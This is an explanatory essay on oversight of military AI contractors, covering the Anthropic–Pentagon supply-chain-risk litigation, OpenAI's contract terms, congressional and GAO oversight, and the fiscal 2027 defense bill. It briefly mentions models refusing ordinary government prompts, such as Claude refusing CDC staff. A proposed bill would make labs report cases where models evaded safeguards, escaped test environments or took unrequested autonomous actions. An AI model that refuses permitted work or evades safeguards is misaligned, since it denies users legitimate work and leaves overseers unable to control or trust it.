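On December 7, 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over another Israeli system, the app that Palestinians must use to request military permits to work, seek medical care or visit family. The groups say that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and login functions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. They cite technical logs from a whistleblower inside Microsoft, which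 Amnesty International's security specialists have reviewed. Providers keep such logs on every customer, but the regulator received these only because of the leak.

European regulators have much less ability to oversee Nimbus. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centers in Israel for it, and Globes reports that the purpose was to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

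## Can a company's limits on use serve as oversight?

Microsoft's terms allowed it to cut off part of the Israeli military's cloud service, while Google and Amazon had agreed not to restrict Israel's use of their cloud services. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the Pentagon used its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk and dropped it. The court cases that followed are the best evidence available of how much a supplier's limits can do.

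### Two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's rules for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these arrangements, which neither side disputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

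The two limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on use in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

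On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule, giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Tillipman explains that this in effect meant removing any vendor restriction that went beyond the law. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

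Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

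| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban | April 8: the judges refused to pause the designation |
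| Main ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| What comes next | Observers expect the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the narrower law's definition of a risk. The whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access,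 change or shut down a model once the military has it.

The appeals court deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the label, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon buys AI "during an active military conflict", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. But it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and sped up the case.

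Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court reasoned that Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" did not settle the matter either, because the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one during training.

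CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling depended heavily on the definitions of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant or allow. Under those definitions, a vendor that openly enforces a limit in its contract can count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception, and that the majority's reading would cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

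The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals judges concluded that officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin's account seems more convincing, because she could point to Michael's complaint in his memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say that "we are very close here" on a contract.

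The label under the 2018 law remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. On November 20, he thought a rehearing was likely.

The military did not wait for the outcome before dropping Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave it 180 days from early March to remove them. The military missed that deadline, and on September 11 it was preparing to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved the work Claude did in Maven to other models (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono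 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, carrying the BBC story). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar had good reason to present the switch as smooth, but his statement and the BBC's report suggest that later accounts of the military still struggling to remove Claude were out of date.

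Anthropic's limits therefore kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but they did not restrict the military, which replaced Claude in about seven months.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

OpenAI claimed that its own Pentagon deal included protections on the same subjects. It has published only parts of the agreement. The table compares those parts with the terms Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
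| --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Broad military and intelligence use, with exceptions | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "intentional" domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Whatever the law and Pentagon policy allow |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Could use Claude | Need a new agreement |
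| Who decides whether a use is allowed | Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits | The government, at least at the time of use |
| Technical enforcement | None on Claude Gov | Cloud-only access, safety software and cleared OpenAI staff |

The biggest difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits is who interprets them. Anthropic listed forbidden uses, while OpenAI's published terms refer to laws and policies that already bind the military. Tillipman points out that the government is "the first and often only interpreter" of those laws and policies when it acts. If Pentagon lawyers decide that a kind of surveillance is legal, the contract allows it until someone with authority over them disagrees.

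OpenAI tried to keep looser rules in future from loosening its contract by tying the terms to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Outsiders can't tell how this works without the contract's full text. It may also give little protection on autonomous weapons, because the Department can waive its current policy on them. A weapon built under such a waiver might satisfy both that policy and the contract.

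OpenAI added the surveillance clause in the March 2 amendment, after a public backlash. Tillipman questions two parts of its wording. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", could either reinforce the ban or be a condition on it. She thinks the structure of the agreement supports the second reading, under which the clause forbids only what the law already forbids.

Her other doubt concerns the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts from a large collection of intercepted messages, and it returns profiles of 300 Americans who had written to him. The Pentagon could argue that nobody had intentionally used the model for domestic surveillance, because the analyst meant to study the dealer, even though the Americans' profiles would now be in a military database. Tillipman suggests that either a definition covering foreseeable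 by-products like these or a required procedure whenever they appear would close the gap.

Anthropic's wording would not clearly settle this case either, since surveillance of 300 people may not count as "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's amendment is broader in that it isn't limited to mass surveillance. It also came with an exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies that Anthropic's terms lacked. In April, even while the two sides were in court, news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work.

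Much less is known about Google's and xAI's terms. Both companies accepted lawful use as the standard, but their agreements for classified networks are not public. Either could be the unnamed company whose agreement, according to AP, calls for human oversight of some autonomous missions.

Hegseth's deadline for putting the clause into every contract passed in early July. Any protections Google and xAI negotiated therefore probably come with a general permission for lawful use, as OpenAI's do. The General Services Administration, the government's civilian purchasing agency, has drafted a similar rule. According to Tillipman, it would prohibit AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of a vendor's own policies.

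### How would a company enforce a limit?

Suppose OpenAI came to believe that a military unit was using its model to track people at a protest in Ohio. Under a standard federal contract, the company would normally have to keep working while it pursued a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The process can take months or years, and the usual remedy is money. OpenAI could probably claim little, since the surveillance would have cost it nothing. The harm would fall on the protesters, who are not parties to the contract.

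OpenAI probably has even less to rely on. Papers that The Intercept obtained show that its deal amends the 2025 prototype agreement, which is an OTA. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTAs, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated, which are not public.

A company can also withdraw its product, if the contract lets it. This is a drastic response to one improper use, and it comes after the use has happened. The Pentagon may not let the company withdraw, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed.

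Integrators also make the limits harder to enforce. Palantir and the other partners that supplied Claude to the military had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If a military command had broken one of the limits, Anthropic's most direct claim would probably have been against a partner that had not made the decision and was an important customer. An integrator may have agreed to different terms with the government, so the developer's contract does not fully determine how the military uses the model.

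A company also has to find out about a breach before it can object. Lin described Anthropic's policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Somebody with the right clearance, such as the inspector general, might learn a good deal from them.

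Anthropic has asked about a particular operation on only one documented occasion, and the question was used against it. An executive raised Claude's role with a contractor. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the episode in March as a reason to distrust the company. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality or only about whether Claude could do the job. A supplier could reasonably ask about either, and other suppliers now know that the Pentagon may hold such a question against them.

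Technical safeguards can work where contract terms fail, because they act before harm occurs. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers that screen the military's requests in its cloud. If it describes its controls accurately, OpenAI can learn of misuse and perhaps block it, while Anthropic could do neither.

The published terms do not settle what happens if the software blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would object, since he told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remark suggests that the Pentagon is tolerating the safeguard for now.

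The September ruling makes OpenAI's position look even weaker. If "manipulate" means to control and "deny" means to decline to allow, software that refuses a general's lawful request seems to fit the definition better than Anthropic's written limit did. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon agreed to the software, but Anthropic's limits were also in terms that governed the Pentagon's use for about two years before officials objected. The White House's June memorandum against vendor interference weakens OpenAI's position further.

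Officials have practical reasons to dislike vendor filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the agency and fixed the problem. Soldiers under attack may not be able to wait for a fix, as a public health office usually can.

### Who should set the limits?

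Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Amodei conceded much of this principle in his public refusal, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted an operational role comes from Michael. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. If he remembers this correctly, it would have been a bad arrangement, because a commander facing an incoming attack should not have to wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the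 usage policy. But if only the company can grant exceptions to that policy, it has some say over operations.

Officials also argue that the limits are unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that is true, a written ban would barely have restricted the Pentagon. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's language on the same subjects within hours, which suggests that its real objection was to a company deciding what the ban covers.

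Amodei replies to Parnell that "illegal" covers less than people assume, because Congress wrote the surveillance laws before software could combine scattered records on millions of people. Members of Congress have introduced bills on both subjects, and until one passes, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit that goes beyond current law. This is the best argument for private limits, but it supports them only as a stopgap. Tillipman, who criticizes the Pentagon's approach, doesn't think contracts should set these limits at all. Contracts bind only the parties who sign them, those parties can rewrite them in a weekend, and the public has no part in negotiating them. She wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

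Anthropic's two limits also don't deserve equal respect. The limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a judgment about the product. A developer that has tested its model is well placed to warn that the model makes too many mistakes to fire weapons on its own, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify a truck for a load it can't carry. The Pentagon could check the warning with its own tests, and the limit should end when the model is good enough. The surveillance limit depends much more on a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and Anthropic has no special authority to make that judgment for the country.

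A company, like any business, has the right to turn down work. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and the Pentagon did so within hours. A refusal to sell becomes something like a veto only when the military can't manage without the seller. The Pentagon had let itself get close to that position by depending on a single AI vendor, which it can fix by adding suppliers.

The September ruling reaches further, because it allows the government to exclude a company that insists on a limit and to make other contractors stop using that company too. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the majority has given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic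 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic is not neutral, and the ruling concerns a supplier whose model was already inside military systems. A company with firm objections would probably be safest refusing before its first sale, though that is when it knows least about how the military will use its product.

Company limits are also a poor substitute for law because companies can drop them. Anthropic had already loosened its terms considerably for national security customers, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in 2025. The limits also leave out a lot. Anthropic's surveillance ban protects only Americans, and its policy would not have kept Claude out of the Iran campaign as long as a person approved each strike, which Amodei believed had happened.

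### What the fight told the public

Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce its reasons for the designation. Anthropic did not see the documents behind it until after filing the case. Lin's order quotes the private emails, Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's memo. It also describes how the military receives Claude. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Few outsiders had known this much about how any frontier model enters military use.

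The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the Pentagon's worries about hidden behavior in Claude should apply equally to the products that replaced it. At a hearing on July 30, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, as Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reported for AP. That argument helped justify excluding Anthropic, but it is also an official statement that the Pentagon can't fully inspect the AI it now uses on classified networks.

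The case drew in people who rarely comment on defense contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, investors, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Almost all supported Anthropic, and the only outside brief for the Pentagon came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

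The lawsuits revealed much less about how the military used Claude. Lin's account of the facts includes little about what commands did with it, and the Maduro operation came up only because Michael had complained about the executive's question. The two sides were arguing over which future uses to allow. The filings explain the contract dispute well but don't show whether Claude helped select the school in Minab.

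Without a company, there would have been no such record of the dispute. If Army programmers had built the model and objected to the same two uses, their superiors could have reassigned them, and they would have had no contract to defend in court. The public reaction to Anthropic's exclusion also pushed OpenAI to amend its terms within three days.

Other suppliers may be less willing to object in public, however. In his memo, Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press against it, and Hegseth told the company that other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. A group of 38 people who work in AI warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those who understand the technology best. Her ruling, if it survives appeal, would protect a supplier that criticizes the Pentagon in public, but it would not protect the supplier's contract. Anthropic estimated that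 the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. A smaller company with the same objections might well keep them private.

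## Can Congress and its auditors reach the contractors?

Tillipman wants Congress, rather than contracts, to set the limits on military AI. To do this well, lawmakers need to know what the military has bought and how it uses it. Congress can legally get nearly any document from a defense contractor, but it mostly relies on the Department's reports about its own conduct, which cover suppliers only incidentally.

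### Who can make a company answer

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company is free to ignore the letter. In March 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, and five Democratic colleagues wrote to six AI companies, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (2026). They asked about the companies' work for the Pentagon, the rules for military use of their technology, and their internal controls in case the military misuses it.

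The senators could ask these questions of someone other than the Pentagon only because the suppliers were private companies. But they wrote to the companies roughly three weeks after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a company that answered frankly would have risked its relationship with the Pentagon.

A congressional committee has much more power than a single member. It can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, on any subject on which Congress could pass a law. The FOIA exemption that lets officials redact business secrets from contracts does not apply, because FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department reads that rule as protecting committees, not individual members, so a senator who files a FOIA request alone gets the same redactions as a reporter. Members of Congress also do not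 need a security clearance to see classified information, although their staff do, so classification limits a committee much less than it limits the press.

The chair or a majority of the committee usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, so the minority party can't issue one on its own. A chair who supports a program has little reason to subpoena its supplier. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

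Hearings work best when a member already has the evidence. Representative Wittman could reveal the injuries from the Army's headset because he had the test results. When members lack such evidence, a witness can give an answer that is hard to check, as Hegseth did when he told senators that "humans make decisions" in the Iran war.

### Holding back money

Congress passes two main defense laws each year. The NDAA sets policy and authorizes spending, and the appropriations act supplies the money. Lawmakers can use either one to forbid spending until the Department meets a condition.

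Congress used this power on Maven in 2022, when it held up the Pentagon's plan to transfer the project to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of it the following year. That hold concerned which government office would run Maven, not what the contractors did. Withholding half of the funding for the Army's new command network, as Congress considered doing in late 2025, would have affected Anduril and its partners directly.

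Lawmakers can also penalize individual officials. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would limit travel money for several of them (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Two sections apply to the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose office negotiated with Anthropic. Another would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. A separate section would withhold funds until the Department reports on and revises its fast-track process for buying software. Limiting travel money is a mild punishment, but it affects officials who can get a missing report written.

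Congress's control over spending works poorly as a check on small agreements. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each of the four AI labs in July 2025 is about 0.0002 percent of that, so lawmakers are unlikely to notice a prototype of this size, let alone attach conditions to it. Maven should be easier to control once it is a permanent program with its own budget line, at least for the members who can see its classified budget.

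### What GAO can examine

GAO investigates mainly because a committee asks it to or a law requires it to. Standard federal contracts normally let GAO examine the contractor's records that relate directly to the contract and interview its employees about them. These contracts do not require the contractor to create records it would not otherwise keep.

For the vehicle classifier in the drone-video example, GAO could obtain separate error rates for military and civilian vehicles if the company had recorded them. If the company had calculated only its single figure of 95 percent, GAO would get that figure, and somebody else would have to run the separate tests.

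GAO can also subpoena a company, but only for records it already has a right to see by law or agreement. Its access therefore depends largely on the type of contract. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) fall outside the standard clauses. Section 4022 of Title 10, the law on prototype OTAs, has separate rules for GAO access that do not cover every agreement or company. Officials who want audit rights have to ask for them, often from firms that are new to defense work and have never had a government audit.

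GAO has mostly studied military AI through the Department's own records. In 2023 it reported that the Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In 2025 it found the errors in the Department's list of production contracts that grew out of OTAs, which Congress would not have learned about from the Department. Both findings concern purchasing. GAO has not told Congress whether a particular company's model is accurate enough for targeting, and even if it did, it could only recommend a change.

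### The reports that Congress already requires

Congress has added reporting duties on military AI in each of the last three defense policy laws. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the main ones.

| Subject | When Congress hears | What it learns | Does it cover vendors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | Approvals and deployments, including systems with a waiver | Not specifically |
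| Waivers of the autonomous weapons policy | Within 30 days of each waiver | The reason, the system and the expected duration | Not specifically |
| Changes to that policy | Within 30 days of each change | What changed and why | No |
| Assessment of AI models | Within 30 days of each major milestone | Progress on standards for testing and approving models | Yes, since the Department uses vendors' models |
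| Security of AI systems | Status update due in June 2026 | Progress on protecting AI against theft and tampering | Yes, through rules for contractors |
| Preparing for advanced AI | One report, due January 31, 2027 | Policy, forecasts and safeguards | Indirectly |

All of these go to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Basumallik and colleagues mention no duty to publish any of them. The waiver notices come closest to being public because they must be unclassified, so members who receive them can discuss them openly, except for any classified annex the Department adds.

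The policy behind the first three rows is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

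The directive covers weapons. The Maven Smart System recommends targets, and a person then approves each strike, so the yearly report on autonomous weapons probably leaves it out, even though its role in the Minab school strike is in dispute. The Department also is not required to update its waiver notices to Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require those updates.

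Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law is the rule that comes closest to testing what vendors sell, and it would cover Maven. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and compliance with the 2020 ethical principles. The Department must then assess every "major" AI system it uses.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, and systems used solely for research or testing are exempt. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but the brigade's classifier, with perhaps 30 analysts, does not, even if commanders use it to pick targets. A count of users is easy to administer, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

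The timetable is also slow. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method, and the Department has until January 2028 to apply it. The first required assessment of Maven may come almost two years after the military used it to help plan strikes on Iran. Meanwhile, Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release. Congress also set no minimum performance standards. This avoids putting standards into law that would soon be out of date, but it leaves the Department to decide what counts as good enough.

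The security rule in section 1513 reaches companies most directly. It requires the Department to change its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI follow new security practices against insider threats and attempts to poison the data a model learns from. The Department must weigh the benefits of these practices against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Hegseth's January strategy, with its slogan "speed wins", suggests it will favor speed.

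A required report can also become a formality. Section 1535 created a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget and required only that it meet every three months and report by January 31, 2027. The Department had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. At the end of June there was no public sign that it had done so, and the law did not require it to tell anyone. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee from becoming a formality.

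### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on March 23, 2026, after he had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. She wanted to see the contracts and objected that a standard allowing every lawful use could permit serious harm to civilians and to Americans' civil liberties.

In a second letter, on July 6, Warren (2026) wrote that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Department had provided no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. By then the Department had announced its agreements with eight companies. Warren gave Hegseth two weeks to answer ten questions, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

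Many of her questions were about the text of the agreements. She asked for the full terms with each company, including changes either side proposed during negotiations, and whether all eight had the same terms. She also asked whether the Department had offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic, whether OpenAI's terms were still those of February 28, and how xAI's February agreement differed from the ones announced in May.

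Comparing the terms would answer questions that the public record leaves open. If the Department had accepted a limit from a competitor that it refused to accept from Anthropic, the Department's claim that Anthropic's limits made the company a security risk would look much weaker. If all eight companies had accepted identical terms, the protections OpenAI advertised would be less distinctive than it suggested.

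Warren also asked why the Department had picked the start-up Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. She gave no evidence that anyone had.

Her remaining questions were about how the Department uses AI. She asked whether it uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, which tools it uses, and how it checks that the targeting information is accurate. She also asked how it decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether it runs AI on bulk data about Americans, including data it buys commercially, and whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance. Finally, she asked how it tests different companies' models against each other for the same task. Honest answers would let Congress do much of what oversight requires, since they would cover both what the systems are for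 and how well they work.

A letter from one senator in the minority party does not oblige the Department to answer. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the committee, could ask for the same papers on the committee's behalf, and the Department would find it much harder to refuse. The Department had some reason for caution in the spring and summer, because it was still finalizing terms with some of the companies and fighting Anthropic in court. Neither the negotiations nor the lawsuit would prevent it from showing the contracts to the committee in private.

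In September, The Intercept published redacted records from its FOIA lawsuit. The public then knew more about the 2025 agreements and OpenAI's amendment than Warren said the Department had told Congress by July.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The NDAA for fiscal 2027 could change this more than any other bill, but its final contents are not settled. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different text on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. The committee and all but one of its subcommittees debated that text in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, so the public can read the resulting rules on military AI but cannot find out who argued against them.

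The bill then stalled on the Senate floor. Senate leaders moved to take it up in June and again on July 27, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put protections into the final version. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only House documents and no compromise text. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any provision that follows.

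The Senate committee's text goes further on AI. It largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on June 8, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The Arms Control Association describes it as a framework that emphasizes human responsibility while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The draft also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

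The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The Senate text keeps the phrase but adds practical requirements. People must be able to supervise a system, step in and shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give its operators enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would also ban using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets.

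The record-keeping rule would apply to the Department, but only the vendor could build the records into a system like Maven. The word "logic" may be hard to apply to a neural network, which, unlike a conventional program, has no explicit rule to log. The best available record might be the input, the model version and the confidence score. That would still be very useful in a case like Minab, where it could show investigators which database entry had led to the recommendation and how old the entry was.

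Putting the review of autonomous weapons into law would also protect it from the Pentagon. Today the review exists only as policy, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not address the existing waivers for urgent military needs, so it is unclear whether they would survive.

The committee's planned database of failures and near misses would also cover unintended behavior. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. In the drone-video example, an analyst who caught the classifier labeling a school bus as a troop carrier would record the mistake in the database, and a tester could see whether other units had reported the same error. How much the database helps oversight depends on who can read the entries.

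**The House text** leaves more to the Department. It would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, although the White House's June memorandum had already ordered an update within 90 days. It would also require the policy to include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. This is a good requirement because it would tell investigators whom to question. The Senate text would be more useful for finding out what the machine did.

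Some of the provisions that matter most for contractors don't mention AI. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both chambers would make "government purpose rights", which let other contractors use a company's code, the default. The Army got no such rights to Palantir's new code for Maven, so this default could put officials in a stronger position next time.

The change may not reach far into commercial software, however. Field notes that the Senate defines the rights more narrowly than the House and does not address how they would pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. That leaves out the firms whose code the Pentagon has had the most trouble getting. A similar right-to-repair proposal failed last year.

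The House would also lighten some oversight of companies by limiting the contract clauses that apply to commercial products and having officials monitor contractors' business systems according to risk. Concentrating on risky contractors is sensible when auditors are scarce. Having fewer clauses in commercial contracts could weaken oversight, since the government already starts from the seller's terms, but the effect depends on which clauses are cut.

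### Making the labs report

In October Banks and Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report to the Pentagon, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write the rules.

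The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had asked for. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

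The bill's two sponsors stress different dangers. Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needs more visibility to stop insider threats, as adversaries are trying to steal American technology. Gillibrand worried that the Pentagon is deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The same reports could address both concerns, which may be why the bill has support from both parties.

They would also be easier to check than the risk forecasts the Pentagon asked the labs for in 2025. A report that a model escaped its test environment on a certain day is either true or false, while a forecast about a future model can be vague without being wrong. A company that had certified its disclosures as complete would be in trouble if a missing incident came out.

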